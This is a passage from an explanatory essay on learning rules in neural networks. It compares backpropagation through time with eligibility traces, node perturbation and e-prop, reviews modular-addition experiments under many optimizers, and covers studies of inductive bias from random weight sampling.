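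Another method, real-time recurrent learning, computes the same gradient without going backward. It tracks how much the present activity would change if the weight changed. In the loop, this value is 1 after the first step, 1 after the second and 0.75 after the third, and multiplying it by the error of −1 gives the same −0.75. But in a network of n neurons, tracking the effect of every weight on every neuron takes about n⁴ operations per step. For 100 neurons that is 100 million operations, compared with about 10,000 to run the network itself. A synapse would also need information about neurons it has no contact with.

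### Rewards and fading traces

The least demanding alternative is for each synapse to keep a temporary mark of its recent activity, called an eligibility trace. If a reward signal arrives before the trace fades, the synapse changes in proportion to both the signal and the remaining trace. Neuroscientists call this a three-factor rule, because the change depends on the sending neuron's activity, the receiving neuron's activity and a broadcast signal such as dopamine. (Dopamine may also drive slow learning that produces a faster learning process in the network's activity.) Bellec and colleagues point to calcium ions and activated CaMKII, the enzyme in O'Reilly's theory, as possible physical forms of the trace.

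Node perturbation is a version of this idea with a clear link to the gradient. *Biologically plausible learning in recurrent neural networks reproduces neural dynamics* describes it in four steps:

1. Add small random disturbances to the neurons' outputs during an episode.
2. At each synapse, add up the products of the disturbance and the synapse's input at that moment.
3. Measure the reward at the end of the episode.
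4. Change each weight by that sum, multiplied by the difference between the actual and the expected reward.

If a disturbance happens to help, the network becomes more likely to produce the resulting activity without being disturbed. The rule follows the gradient on average without sending errors backward. The problem is that every neuron receives the same reward signal, which includes the effects of all the other neurons' disturbances.

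A small calculation shows how this gets worse as the network grows. Suppose that raising any neuron's output by one unit raises the reward by one unit, and that each neuron's output randomly goes up or down by one unit. Each neuron estimates its own effect, whose true value is always 1, by multiplying the random change in its output by the change in reward.

| Neurons disturbed | Standard deviation of a single estimate | Chance that a single estimate has the right sign | Trials until the noise in the average equals the true effect |
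|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 3.2 | 62% | 10 |
| 101 | 10 | 54% | 100 |
| 10,001 | 100 | 50.4% | 10,000 |

A vectorized signal would give each neuron its correct feedback in one trial. Werfel, Xie and Seung analysed a related case in 2005 and found that, in linear networks with one layer of weights, node perturbation was slower than gradient descent by a factor equal to the number of output neurons, with each method at its best learning rate. Disturbing the neurons at many time steps adds more noise, because a single reward then reflects every disturbance at every step. *Gradient-free training of recurrent neural networks using random perturbations* reduces this problem by using the change in loss at each step instead of over the whole sequence. On its own, though, the change at each step cannot credit a disturbance for its effect on the loss several steps later.

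The calculation doesn't rule out perturbation in the brain. In *A Unified Perspective on Optimization in Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, García Fernández, Ahmad and van Gerven (2025) argue that biological learning may be best understood as this kind of trial and error, with the brain's own noise providing the disturbances. They accept that such methods need more samples and slow down in high-dimensional problems, but say recent versions can perform competitively with backpropagation in neural networks. A brain could also limit the noise by disturbing only the neurons relevant to the current task, but some mechanism would first have to identify them.

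### Synapses that bridge seconds

All of these rules need a trace that lasts until the feedback arrives. The best evidence that synapses can keep one for seconds comes from behavioral timescale plasticity, which Jeffrey Magee's group found in the hippocampus of mice. When the dendrites of a hippocampal neuron produce a long burst of electrical activity, called a plateau potential, synapses that were active up to a few seconds earlier or later can become stronger. One or a few such events can make the neuron respond when the mouse returns to the place where they occurred.

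This finding removes one objection to eligibility traces, since classical plasticity experiments had found effects only when two neurons fired within tens of milliseconds of each other. It is weaker evidence for credit assignment, because a plateau potential can mark a place or moment as worth remembering without carrying information about how much each synapse contributed to an error. The finding also comes from the hippocampus, so it may not generalize to learning in the neocortex.

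### E-prop

Bellec and colleagues combined eligibility traces with error signals fitted to each neuron. Their rule, e-prop, rests on an exact way of writing the gradient for the weight W from neuron i to neuron j:

dE/dW = Σₜ Lⱼᵗ eᵗ

Here E is the loss and the sum runs over time steps. The trace eᵗ measures how much the weight has affected neuron j's output at time t through that neuron's own internal state. The learning signal Lⱼᵗ measures how much neuron j's output at time t affects the loss. The synapse can compute the exact trace as time goes forward, but not the exact learning signal, because neuron j's output may affect the loss later by changing what other neurons do.

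E-prop therefore keeps only the direct effect of neuron j on the network's output. Its learning signal is the sum of the current output errors, each multiplied by a feedback weight to neuron j. It drops the terms in which neuron j affects the loss through the later activity of other neurons. In the three-step loop, where the neuron has no memory except what passes round the loop, e-prop keeps only the last contribution and gives −0.25 instead of −0.75. Dropping these terms reduces the computation to about n² operations per step, the same order as running the network.

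The feedback weights raise the weight transport problem again. Symmetric e-prop copies the output weights, random e-prop uses fixed random weights, as feedback alignment does, and adaptive e-prop adjusts the feedback weights during training.

How far back the trace reaches depends on the neuron. In a simple spiking neuron, the trace fades at the same rate as the voltage across the cell membrane, typically over about 20 milliseconds. But many cortical neurons adapt, meaning each spike makes the next one harder to trigger for a while. Bellec and colleagues report that about 20% of neurons in the mouse visual cortex and 40% in the human frontal lobe do this. This slow change in the firing threshold gives the synapse a much longer trace. After 1,050 milliseconds, a trace with a time constant of 20 milliseconds has shrunk by a factor of about 10²³, but one with a time constant of 2 seconds keeps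 59% of its strength.

### Results against backpropagation through time

Bellec and colleagues chose the 1,050-millisecond gap deliberately. They adapted an experiment in which a rodent runs along a virtual track, sees cues on its left and right, and must later turn towards the side that had more of them. Each simulated trial lasted 2,250 milliseconds, and the error signal was zero until the last 150 milliseconds. E-prop learned the task, though more slowly than backpropagation through time. Without adapting neurons, even backpropagation through time failed, so the type of neuron mattered more than the learning rule on this task.

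They also trained networks of 800 neurons to identify which of 61 speech sounds occurs in each 10-millisecond slice of a recording. A harder version required the whole sequence of sounds in a sentence and used 2,400 neurons. E-prop was nearly as accurate as backpropagation through time on both tasks. For learning from rewards, they multiplied e-prop's neuron-specific signals by a global signal for unexpected reward. A recurrent network of 300 neurons trained this way on the Atari game Fishing Derby matched the performance of standard offline methods and learned to switch between catching fish and avoiding a shark. These results are much better than one would expect from a plain three-factor rule, but the networks are tiny by modern machine learning standards.

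In their most informative test, Bellec and colleagues inserted extra layers between the recurrent network and its output, so that the recurrent neurons could affect the output only through other neurons. Backpropagation through time still learned the cue task, but symmetric e-prop did not, as expected from the terms that e-prop drops. Failures of random e-prop are harder to find, because it sends errors even to neurons with no direct connection to the output. Bellec and colleagues knew of no task on which it performs much worse than backpropagation through time, though they expected to find some, given the failures of random feedback on difficult images.

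### Sharper solutions

A learning rule can match backpropagation's training accuracy and still do worse on new data. *Beyond accuracy* (Liu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) compared backpropagation through time with three truncated rules, which leave out part of the gradient: symmetric e-prop, a similar rule with random feedback, and one that adds chemical signals between nearby cells. Networks with the same architecture, data and objective learned to classify handwritten digits presented as a sequence, produce a set pattern over time, and judge whether two stimuli separated by a delay matched. Training accuracy was mostly comparable, but the truncated rules had larger gaps between training and test accuracy, and those gaps varied more from run to run.

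These rules also reached solutions with higher curvature, where the loss rises more steeply as the weights move away. The two-weight chain shows why a rule might do this. At any of its solutions, the curvature in the steepest direction is w1² + w2², which is 5.5 for weights of 0.93 and 2.15, and 16.25 for weights of 0.5 and 4. With a learning rate of 0.2, backpropagation cannot settle at the sharper solution, because each update multiplies a small error there by 1 − 0.2 × 16.25 = −2.25, so the error grows. A rule that moves only a tenth as far along the gradient multiplies the error by 0.675, so the error shrinks toward zero.

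Liu, Ghosh and colleagues proved a version of this for recurrent networks with a single output and an error only at the last step. They split each approximate update into a part along the true gradient and a part perpendicular to it. The highest curvature at which the rule can settle is inversely proportional to the size of the part along the gradient. In their experiments, this part was between 0.02 and 0.3 times the size of backpropagation's update, so at the same learning rate the limit is roughly 3 to 50 times higher than backpropagation's. A larger learning rate doesn't fix the problem, because it also enlarges the perpendicular part. When they scaled up symmetric e-prop to match backpropagation's progress, the network's values overflowed.

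They then shrank the updates of backpropagation through time to match the truncated rule's progress along the gradient. Its solutions became similarly sharp, and its generalization worsened too. Omitting gradient terms therefore seems to do harm mainly by forcing smaller steps along the gradient. The theorem gives a limit but doesn't predict where training will end, and curvature was only loosely related to generalization in the experiments. The study is good evidence that the learning rule affects which solution a recurrent network reaches, but not that the solutions carry out different algorithms.

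Biologically motivated rules do not always generalize worse. *Recurrent neural networks that learn multi-step visual routines with reinforcement learning* introduced a rule called RELEARNN and tested it on tracing a curve to its end while ignoring other curves. The networks trained with one distracting curve. With ten, those trained by RELEARNN performed about as well as before, while those trained by backpropagation through time did less well. RELEARNN uses an extra network to carry credit back along the curve from the chosen endpoint, so it keeps the kind of indirect influence that e-prop drops.

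### Comparison with brain recordings

In *Can Biologically Plausible Temporal Credit Assignment Rules Match BPTT for Neural Similarity?*, Liu, Yang and Cueva (2025) asked which learning rule makes a network's activity more like a monkey's. They compared trained networks with three sets of recordings, using a distance that ignores rotations of the activity pattern and is smaller for closer matches. The last column gives the distance between two groups of neurons from the same recordings, as a rough standard for a good match.

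| Recordings | Backpropagation through time | E-prop | Before training | Other recorded neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatsopoulos 2007 | 0.395 | 0.442 | 0.538 | 0.401 |
| Sussillo 2015 | 0.406 | 0.411 | 0.498 | 0.373 |
| Mante 2013 | 0.721 | 0.727 | 0.800 | 0.704 |

On the Sussillo and Mante recordings, e-prop achieved more than 90% of backpropagation through time's improvement over an untrained network. On the Hatsopoulos recordings it achieved only about two-thirds, so the claim that the two rules are comparable is weaker there. Node perturbation and evolutionary methods produced activity less similar to the recordings at the same task accuracy.

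The size of the starting weights mattered more than the choice between the two rules. On the Sussillo task, changing it moved the value for networks trained by backpropagation through time from 0.461 to 0.398, while the largest difference between the rules at any one starting size was 0.014. Liu, Yang and Cueva say that their method cannot identify the brain's learning rule, because different rules may lead to similar activity after learning. Matching the networks for accuracy also limits the comparison to tasks that both rules can learn. The rules should differ most on tasks that e-prop cannot learn, so recordings from animals doing such tasks would be more revealing.

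### Ten steps of thinking

Suppose a recurrent network chooses a move by considering candidates over ten internal steps. At step 1, a weight w drives a neuron that proposes the first candidate. Other neurons evaluate it, compare it with later candidates and produce a choice at step 10, when the network receives its only error or reward. The proposing neuron has no direct connection to the output. In a simplified case, the input to w is 1, the signal passes through nine connections of strength 0.9, and the final error is −1. The gradient for w is then −1 × 0.9⁹, or about −0.39.

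| Rule | What reaches the weight w |
|---|---|
| Backpropagation through time | −0.39, after storing and reversing all ten steps |
| Three-factor rule | The same reward signal as every other synapse, if the trace lasts until step 10 |
| Node perturbation | −0.39 on average, with noise from every neuron's disturbance at every step |
| Symmetric e-prop | 0, because the feedback weight copies an output connection that doesn't exist |
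| Random e-prop | The error times a random feedback weight and what is left of the trace, with no guarantee of the right sign |

With 100 neurons and ten steps, 1,000 disturbances affect one reward. If their effects are similar in size, node perturbation needs about 1,000 trials before the noise in its average is as small as the signal. Giving the proposing neuron a direct connection to the output would make symmetric e-prop's signal nonzero, but the signal would reflect only the neuron's direct effect on the output, not whether the candidate was worth evaluating.

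The equations suggest, though experiments have not established, that a truncated rule would limit how well a network learns to search. The network might learn to choose well among the candidates its earlier steps happened to produce, since the choosing neurons are close to the output, but it would have more trouble learning to propose better candidates. It might also learn a direct response that needs no search. Backpropagation through time has no such obstacle over ten steps, and engineers used it to train the Sokoban-playing network that learned to plan. The test in which e-prop failed behind extra layers supports this reasoning, but that task involved counting cues rather than comparing plans.

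A brain might get around this obstacle. *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience* (2016) suggests that memory systems could "spatialize" temporal credit assignment. If the network still held the first candidate in memory at step 10, along with the input that prompted it, a rule with no access to the past could assign the credit at that step. Bellec and colleagues note that a learned estimate of future reward can also give a synapse early information about later losses. A network that estimated how good its options were after each step could assign credit to the first proposal at step 2. Signals like RELEARNN's could carry credit back through the intermediate neurons. The inference is therefore strongest for plain e-prop and weak for a brain that combines several of these mechanisms. A direct test would be to train the same planning network by backpropagation through time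 and by e-prop, then check each version for a search circuit.

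## One arithmetic task trained under many learning rules

Comparing the algorithms that one network learns under several learning rules is easiest on a task whose algorithm researchers already know. Sager and colleagues did this with modular addition, in what seems to be the most direct test so far of whether the learning rule changes the algorithm.

### Adding on a circle of 31 numbers

The networks add two whole numbers from 0 to 30 and subtract 31 if the sum is 31 or more, so 20 + 15 gives 4. Sager and colleagues trained them on 60% of the 961 possible pairs and tested them on the rest. Each network had about 90,000 weights, with two hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons and 31 outputs. Each output scored one possible answer, and the network's answer was the one with the highest score.

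Networks that learn the task use the angle procedure from the clock face, but at several speeds at once. At frequency k, the number a becomes the angle 360° × ka/31, which the network holds as a cosine and a sine. Hidden neurons combine the angles of a and b into the angle of their sum, and each candidate answer c gets the score

score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/31).

Every term equals 1 when c is correct. One frequency would be enough in principle, but some wrong answers would score almost as high as the correct one. For 20 + 15 with k = 1, the correct answer 4 scores 1 and the wrong answer 5 scores 0.98. With frequencies 1, 5 and 12 together, the correct answer scores 3 and the best wrong answer scores 1.80. Researchers call this a Fourier method because it builds the answer from waves of different frequencies.

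### Grokking

The networks trained with backpropagation got every training pair right by epoch 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Their accuracy on unseen pairs was still zero at epoch 300 and passed 95% only between epochs 1,220 and 1,450. Power and colleagues reported this kind of delay, called grokking, in 2022. Sager and colleagues counted a run as grokking only if at least 500 epochs separated perfect training accuracy from 95% test accuracy.

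According to *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), Nanda and colleagues found three phases in such training. In memorization, the network stores the training answers. In circuit formation, it builds the angle circuit while still relying on the stored answers. In cleanup, it removes the stored answers. The usual explanation for cleanup is weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step.

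### The rules

The reference rule was backpropagation with Adam, an optimizer that scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, plus weight decay. Sager and colleagues compared it with several alternatives:

- Eight other optimizers took Adam's place and received the same backpropagated gradients.
- Credit equalization gave every neuron in the first hidden layer a learning signal of the same size but kept the signal's direction.
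- Deep feedback control replaced the gradient with a signal from a controller.
- Feedback alignment and direct feedback alignment sent errors back through fixed random weights.
- Sign-only descent kept the sign of each weight's gradient and discarded its size.
- Three artificial rules added a sideways push to the gradient, so that the update pointed about 66 degrees away from it.

In deep feedback control, a controller compares the network's output with a target 60% of the way to the correct output, and pushes on every layer until the output reaches that target. Each synapse then changes in proportion to its input times the difference between its neuron's activity with and without the push. This resembles equilibrium propagation, except that the push is strong and comes from a separate controller.

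### One algorithm in circuits of different sizes

Several checks provide evidence that every generalizing rule led to the angle procedure. Sager and colleagues fitted the cosine formula to the reference network's scores on the training pairs, and the fitted formula alone got every unseen pair right. The same was true for the network trained with credit equalization. They also removed all but six of the 15 possible frequencies from the reference network's input weights. Accuracy was 86% when they kept the six strongest frequencies and 40% when they kept six random ones. Scores from networks trained under different rules correlated about as strongly (0.43 to 0.47) as scores from two reference networks with different starting weights (0.45).

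The formula explains 57% of the variation in the reference network's scores, 42% under credit equalization and 90% under deep feedback control. In the reference network, the unexplained part varied a lot with the starting weights, so the runs are unlikely to share a second algorithm. Here, "the same algorithm" means only that the networks share a core procedure, and they may also do other things.

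The circuits differed much more. Sager and colleagues measured their size as an effective number of neurons, (Σaⱼ)²/Σaⱼ², where aⱼ is the length of neuron j's vector of outgoing weights. Four neurons with lengths 1, 1, 1 and 1 count as four, while lengths of 3, 1, 0 and 0 count as 1.6.

| Learning rule | Effective neurons, out of 256 | Epochs from fitting the training data to generalizing |
|---|---|---|
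| Backpropagation with Adam | 154 | 1,300–1,550 |
| LARS | 157 | 500–650 |
| Lion | 137 | 650–700 |
| RMSProp | 120 | 1,200–1,350 |
| Adafactor | 133 | 1,200–1,350 |
| LAMB | 139 | 2,150–2,400 |
| Muon | 134 | 7,450–7,800 |
| Shampoo | 142 | 12,200–13,100 |
| Nero | 252 | 4,450–7,000 |
| Deep feedback control | 235 | 520–610 |
| Credit equalization, then Adam | 254 | over 1,350 |

Credit equalization is the cleanest comparison because it changes nothing else in the reference rule. It lowered test accuracy from 99.8% to 97.6% and barely changed the training loss. Switching it on in a network that had already generalized spread the circuit over more than 95% of the layer within 300 epochs.

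The reason is the balance between learning and weight decay within each neuron. The reference rule adds the decay term to the gradient before Adam rescales the total. If a neuron's gradient is 0.01 and its decay term is 0.001, the step mostly improves the fit. If the gradient is only 0.0001, the decay term is ten times larger, and Adam enlarges the total into a full-sized step that mostly shrinks the neuron's weights. About 84 neurons ended up nearly unused this way. Equalizing the gradients while keeping each neuron's ratio of gradient to decay left the circuit concentrated, and changing only the decay spread it out. These results are good evidence for the explanation.

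When the researchers retrained the addition networks on subtraction, those with circuits concentrated in few neurons took 640 epochs. Those with spread-out circuits took 1,540, about as long as a new network (1,410). Much of the difference came from the concentrated networks' nearly unused neurons, which were available for the new task. The spread-out networks, however, were more robust to random deletion of neurons.

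This effect depends heavily on how the optimizer applies decay. Networks trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam that applies decay separately, already used 91% of the layer, and equalization raised this only to 96%. In a language model with 30 million weights, the reference combination left 24% of the units in one type of layer nearly unused, while AdamW left 0.9%. So credit sizes probably matter less in networks trained with AdamW than the large differences in the table suggest.

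### Rules that only memorized

Networks trained with feedback alignment, direct feedback alignment, sign-only descent and one of the artificial rules fitted every training pair, but their accuracy on unseen pairs stayed near zero for 15,000 epochs. The learning rule therefore affected which algorithm formed, if memorizing answers counts as an algorithm. The finding that a single algorithm formed applies only to the networks that generalized, and there may be few ways to generalize on a task like this.

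Sager and colleagues explain the failures by how the learning rule interacts with weight decay. Many weight settings give the same training outputs, and decay pulls the network towards the smallest of them. The angle circuit fits the training data with smaller weights than memorization does, so decay gradually moves the network towards it, unless the learning rule keeps pushing the weights elsewhere.

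In the two-weight chain, training only w2 gave weights of 0.5 and 4, whose squares add up to 16.25. Decay would slide the chain along the curve w1w2 = 2 towards 1.41 and 1.41, whose squares add up to 4. (It would also pull the product slightly below 2.) The part of the weights that can still shrink without changing the output, to a first approximation, has size

q = |w1² − w2²| / √(w1² + w2²).

This is 3.91 for weights of 0.5 and 4, 1.60 for the weights of 0.93 and 2.15 that tiny gradient steps reach, and zero when the weights are equal.

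In a full network, q is the length of the weight vector's projection onto the directions that leave the training outputs unchanged. The true gradient has no component in those directions, because moving along them doesn't affect the loss, but other learning signals can have one. If b is that component and λ is the strength of the weight decay, the projected weights v change at the rate −λv − b, so a constant b holds them at −b/λ. With λ = 0.001, a b of length 0.02 would keep q at 20. This is only a guide to the real networks, because it treats the directions as fixed and leaves out Adam's rescaling.

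The measurements agree with the account. At the start of training q was 29.9.

| Learning rule | q at epoch 300 | q at epoch 15,000 | Generalized? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation with Adam | 14.3 | 5.9 | Yes |
| Credit equalization | 14.5 | 7.2 | Yes |
| Deep feedback control | 11.7 | 8.5 | Yes |
| Sideways push redrawn at every step | 15.4 | 5.3 | Yes |
| Sideways push that fades with the loss | 21.9 | 6.6 | Yes |
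| Direct feedback alignment | 27.8 | 26.3 | No |
| Feedback alignment | 28.5 | 26.6 | No |
| Fixed sideways push | 48.9 | 51.8 | No |
| Sign-only descent | 49.1 | 134.7 | No |

At epoch 300, no network had generalized yet, but q already separated the rules that later generalized from those that didn't. However, q is not a universal predictor, since backpropagation with a tenth of the usual decay generalized in all five runs despite a q of 31.3 at that epoch. Smaller differences in q between runs of the same rule did not predict the outcome either.

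The artificial rules give the most useful evidence for judging approximations to backpropagation. All three began with updates about 66 degrees from the gradient, yet the random push that changed at every step did no lasting harm, while the fixed one prevented generalization. Errors in a constant direction accumulate instead of averaging out as varying errors do. When the researchers reduced the fixed push until the update was within about 18 degrees of the gradient, four of five runs grokked. The angle condition of Lillicrap and colleagues, which requires only that updates be within 90 degrees of the gradient on average, is therefore enough for fitting training data but may not be for generalization.

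Random feedback probably works like the fixed push, because it pulls the network towards random weights that stay the same throughout training. The feedback signal shrinks as the output error falls, but its useful and misleading parts shrink together, so the misleading share can remain. Sager and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

A longer run could in principle change the outcome. Shampoo took more than 12,000 epochs to generalize, so a slightly slower rule would still appear to be only memorizing at epoch 15,000. But under feedback alignment q had fallen by only about 2 since epoch 300, so those networks don't seem to have been moving toward generalization.

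### Where the line falls

Deep feedback control, which is not backpropagation, generalized soon after fitting the training data. Sign-only descent, which uses backpropagated gradients, never generalized. Backpropagation with Adam also failed to generalize in all five runs without weight decay. Generalization seems to depend on whether weight decay can remove the memorized solution, which involves the optimizer and the training settings as much as the credit assignment method. The results therefore do not divide into brain-like rules on one side and backpropagation on the other.

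Lion also moves each weight according to a sign, yet it generalized, so sign-based updates don't always prevent generalization. The difference may be that Lion adds decay to the gradient before taking the sign, so a weight with almost no gradient still shrinks. Under sign-only descent, a tiny gradient produces as large a step as any other and can outweigh the decay.

The version of deep feedback control in the experiment still needs weight transport, because it sends the controller's signal back through the network's own forward weights in reverse. The two rules that avoid weight transport both use random feedback, and both failed. The experiment therefore doesn't show that brain-like rules do as well as backpropagation on this task. Sager and colleagues did not try feedback weights that learn, which closed most of the gap on photographs. They tuned deep feedback control over a grid of nine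 combinations of settings but ran the random-feedback rules with the reference settings, so better tuning might help those rules.

Deep feedback control also has a different objective, since its target comes from the squared error while the reference network minimizes cross-entropy. The two kinds of network therefore differ in more than credit assignment, and credit equalization is a better guide to the effect of credit assignment alone.

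The study is a preprint, and most of its results average three to five random starts. Its checks for a shared algorithm cover only modular addition in a small network, where the general procedure is compact and the alternative is a table of a few hundred answers. In a large enough world, a planner might have a similar advantage over a table of memorized moves. A learning rule that works against weight decay could then leave a network with the table. But a planner has to represent actions, consequences and goals, so the table might remain more compact until the world is much larger.

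### Clock, Pizza and the architecture

Architecture might change the algorithm even if the learning rule doesn't. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers on addition modulo 59 and reported two main procedures, Clock and Pizza. Clock is the angle procedure, while Pizza averages the two points on the circle and uses the midpoint's position.

On a clock face, the midpoint of nine and five lies towards seven o'clock. The midpoint of eight and six lies in the same direction but further out, and that of eleven and three lies on the opposite side, towards one o'clock. All three pairs add up to two on the clock, and their midpoints lie on one line through the centre, which identifies the answer. This doesn't work for numbers directly opposite each other. The midpoints of nine and three and of eight and two both fall exactly on the centre, although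 the sums differ. A Pizza network reached 32.8% accuracy with one circle and 91.4% with three circles at different frequencies.

The Clock procedure needs multiplication, which attention can perform, while the Pizza procedure needs only absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily. Zhong and colleagues varied the proportion of attention that was learned, with the rest treating all positions equally. Above a threshold proportion the networks were mostly Clocks, and below it mostly Pizzas. The threshold rose as the networks became wider. Only about a third of the one-layer networks represented numbers on circles, and the rest used stranger arrangements that Zhong and colleagues did not explain.

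Zhong and colleagues distinguished the Clock and Pizza procedures by measuring how much the correct answer's score depends on the distance between the two numbers. The measure is near 0 when distance explains everything and near 1 when it doesn't matter. It was 0.17 for a typical Pizza and 0.85 for a typical Clock. It was above 0.97 for every generalizing network that Sager and colleagues checked, so changing the learning rule produced no Pizzas among them. If Zhong and colleagues are right, architecture influences the algorithm for this task more than the learning rule does.

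Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that conclusion in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*. They re-examined the trained networks from the original study and hundreds of new ones, grouping neurons by frequency and looking at each group's activity as a whole. In both Clock and Pizza networks, the first-layer activity formed the same flat disc, and two dimensions captured more than 99% of its variation. Networks that receive the two numbers side by side, as those of Sager and colleagues do, formed a torus (the surface of a doughnut), and the disc is a simple projection of that torus. They conclude that these networks all carry out versions of one algorithm, and that the Clock representation described earlier doesn't arise naturally.

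*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes the common procedure as an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, neurons with frequency 15 and modulus 59 respond similarly to numbers about four apart, so they narrow the answer to roughly every fourth number. Neurons with other frequencies narrow it to different sets of numbers, and only one number is in all the sets.

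The disagreement is partly about how much detail to consider when deciding whether two procedures are different. If procedures are described broadly, modular addition seems to have essentially one general solution. In that case, finding the same solution under many learning rules is more informative about the task than about the rules.

### Other effects of the optimizer

Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that researchers judge optimizers too much by speed and too little by the kind of solution they reach. They think the optimizer deserves as much attention as the architecture because it also limits which functions the architecture can learn in practice.

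Pascanu and colleagues use small examples, which they describe as closer to thought experiments than to new methods. They trained a network with one hidden layer on three versions of MNIST in turn, each with the pixels shuffled differently. Networks trained with Shampoo remembered the earlier versions better than networks trained with AdamW or plain gradient descent, and their hidden activity occupied fewer dimensions. The researchers suggest that Shampoo makes fewer unnecessary weight changes because it accounts for how changing one weight affects the gradients of others. The evidence supports a difference in representation and forgetting, but it doesn't show that the networks learned different algorithms.

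In *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory*, Zhang and Liu (2026) studied which rules in the data a network learns. One of their tasks was parity, in which the answer is the product of k hidden signs, each +1 or −1. Learning only part of the rule doesn't improve a network's predictions, because any sign left out can flip the answer. They trained small networks with three optimizers and measured accuracy on new examples.

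| Signs to multiply | Gradient descent with momentum | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84.8% | 78.1% | 75.0% |
| 11 | 63.4% | 55.8% | 52.3% |

With up to eight signs, networks trained with any of the three optimizers did well. With 13 or more, all three optimizers gave results close to chance, although the best possible predictor would still have been right more than 90% of the time. The choice of optimizer mattered only in the narrow range between these.

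In another experiment, Muon lost its lead on a rare pattern when Zhang and Liu froze the weights on irrelevant background inputs. The pattern was one of three kinds in the data and made up only 10% of examples. Muon initially reached 67.6% accuracy on it, while Adam reached 56.0% and gradient descent with momentum 55.6%. With the background weights frozen, all three reached between 84% and 89%. In a separate task with many irrelevant inputs, all 20 optimizer settings scored about 50% on the hardest examples. Zhang and Liu retested three of them with the corresponding weights frozen, and those scored around 70%. Removing the irrelevant inputs after training did not help.

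The ranking of learning rules can thus depend on which weights are free to change, so it may not carry over to another setup. Zhang and Liu measured accuracy and did not examine the circuits. All their optimizers used backpropagated gradients, so the study compared ways of using credit signals, not ways of computing them.

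## What random sampling and untrained networks show about architecture

Many learning rules led networks to the same procedure for modular addition. The architecture may explain this, if it makes some functions so much easier to reach than others that the learning rule has little effect on which one a network learns. Researchers have tested that idea without a learning rule. They draw all of a network's weights at random, check whether the network fits the training data, and repeat until they have enough networks that do.

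### How random weights favour some functions

A single neuron with two inputs, each +1 or −1, shows how this can work. The neuron computes ax₁ + bx₂ + c and outputs yes if the result is positive. There are four possible pairs of inputs, so there are 16 possible functions. If a, b and c are random numbers between −1 and 1, some functions turn up more often than others.

| Kind of function | Number of functions | Share of random neurons computing each one |
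|---|---|---|
| Always gives the same answer, or copies or reverses one input | 6 | 1/12 |
| Gives one pair of inputs a different answer from the other three | 8 | 1/16 |
| Depends only on whether the two inputs match | 2 | 0 |

Suppose the training data contain three of the four pairs: yes for (+1, +1), yes for (+1, −1) and no for (−1, +1). Two functions fit these data. One copies the first input, and the other gives yes for every pair except (−1, +1). Of all random neurons, 1/12 compute the first function and 1/16 compute the second, so 4 in 7 of the neurons that fit the data copy the first input. This preference comes from the architecture and the range of the random weights, since no optimizer was used.

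The same calculation works for any network. If P(f) is the share of random networks that compute a function f, and P(S) is the share that fit the training set S, then P(f)/P(S) is the share of fitting networks that compute f. Statisticians call this the Bayesian posterior probability of f.

### Networks found by guessing

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (*Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, 2023) applied this "guess and check" method to LeNet, a small convolutional network. The tasks had two categories and very few training examples, such as 16 handwritten digits. They drew each weight at random from between −1 and 1 and kept the networks that labelled every training example correctly. Those networks classified new images about as accurately as networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which follows the gradient from a few examples at a time. Chiang and colleagues took this as support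 for the volume hypothesis, the idea that solutions that generalize well fill far more of the space of possible weights than solutions that don't. On this view, the optimizer's bias is a secondary effect.

Random sampling works only on tiny problems. Random guessing between two categories gets all 16 of 16 examples right with a probability of 1 in 65,536, and all 32 of 32 with a probability of 1 in 4.3 billion. Random networks don't fit at exactly these rates, but their chances also shrink quickly as the data grow. In larger tests, with up to 1,000 examples in ten categories, Chiang and colleagues used optimizers that try changes to the weights and keep the helpful ones. Those tests are good evidence that a network can generalize without gradients, but weaker evidence for the volume hypothesis, because an optimizer that moves step by step from a starting point may have its own bias.

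In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared the probability that SGD arrives at a given function with that function's posterior probability under random weights. The two correlated closely across a series of standard networks and datasets. A tiny fraction of functions had most of the posterior probability, and SGD mostly found those same functions. They conclude that SGD is "not itself the primary source of inductive bias", although they also describe smaller effects that make the optimizer's results differ from the Bayesian prediction.

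### What gradient descent adds

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, object that the approximation behind Mingard and colleagues' comparison requires infinitely wide networks and so does not apply to practical ones. They also repeated the guessing experiment and found a problem with its starting weights. Their main test used 2,000 LeNets for each method and 16 images of the digits 0 and 7.

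With starting weights between −1 and 1, SGD reached 83.6% accuracy on new images and random sampling reached 82.8%, which agrees with the original finding. With the smaller starting weights that engineers normally use, SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3% without any change to the learning rule, while random sampling's stayed about the same.

A network with large weights produces large outputs, so its loss and gradient are close to zero as soon as it gets its training examples right. Training then practically stops, with the boundary between the two categories still close to some of the examples. Smaller weights leave a useful gradient for longer, and SGD moves the boundary away from the examples. The scale of the weights doesn't affect random sampling, because multiplying all the weights in a ReLU layer by the same positive number doesn't change which category the network predicts.

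Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that random sampling had found. These networks already fitted the training data perfectly, but SGD improved their accuracy on new images in almost every case. SGD found the networks that generalized best even though they were rare in the random sample, which is hard to explain if it merely picks fitting networks in proportion to how common they are.

They then varied the size of the network to separate the optimizer's bias from the architecture's:

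- **Width.** Wider networks generalized better under SGD but not under random sampling. The chance that a random network fitted the data stayed the same. The benefit of width therefore came from SGD.
- **Depth.** Random networks generalized worse as layers were added, and networks trained by SGD did worse or no better. Random networks also became less likely to fit the data. Peleg and Hein attribute this effect to the architecture.

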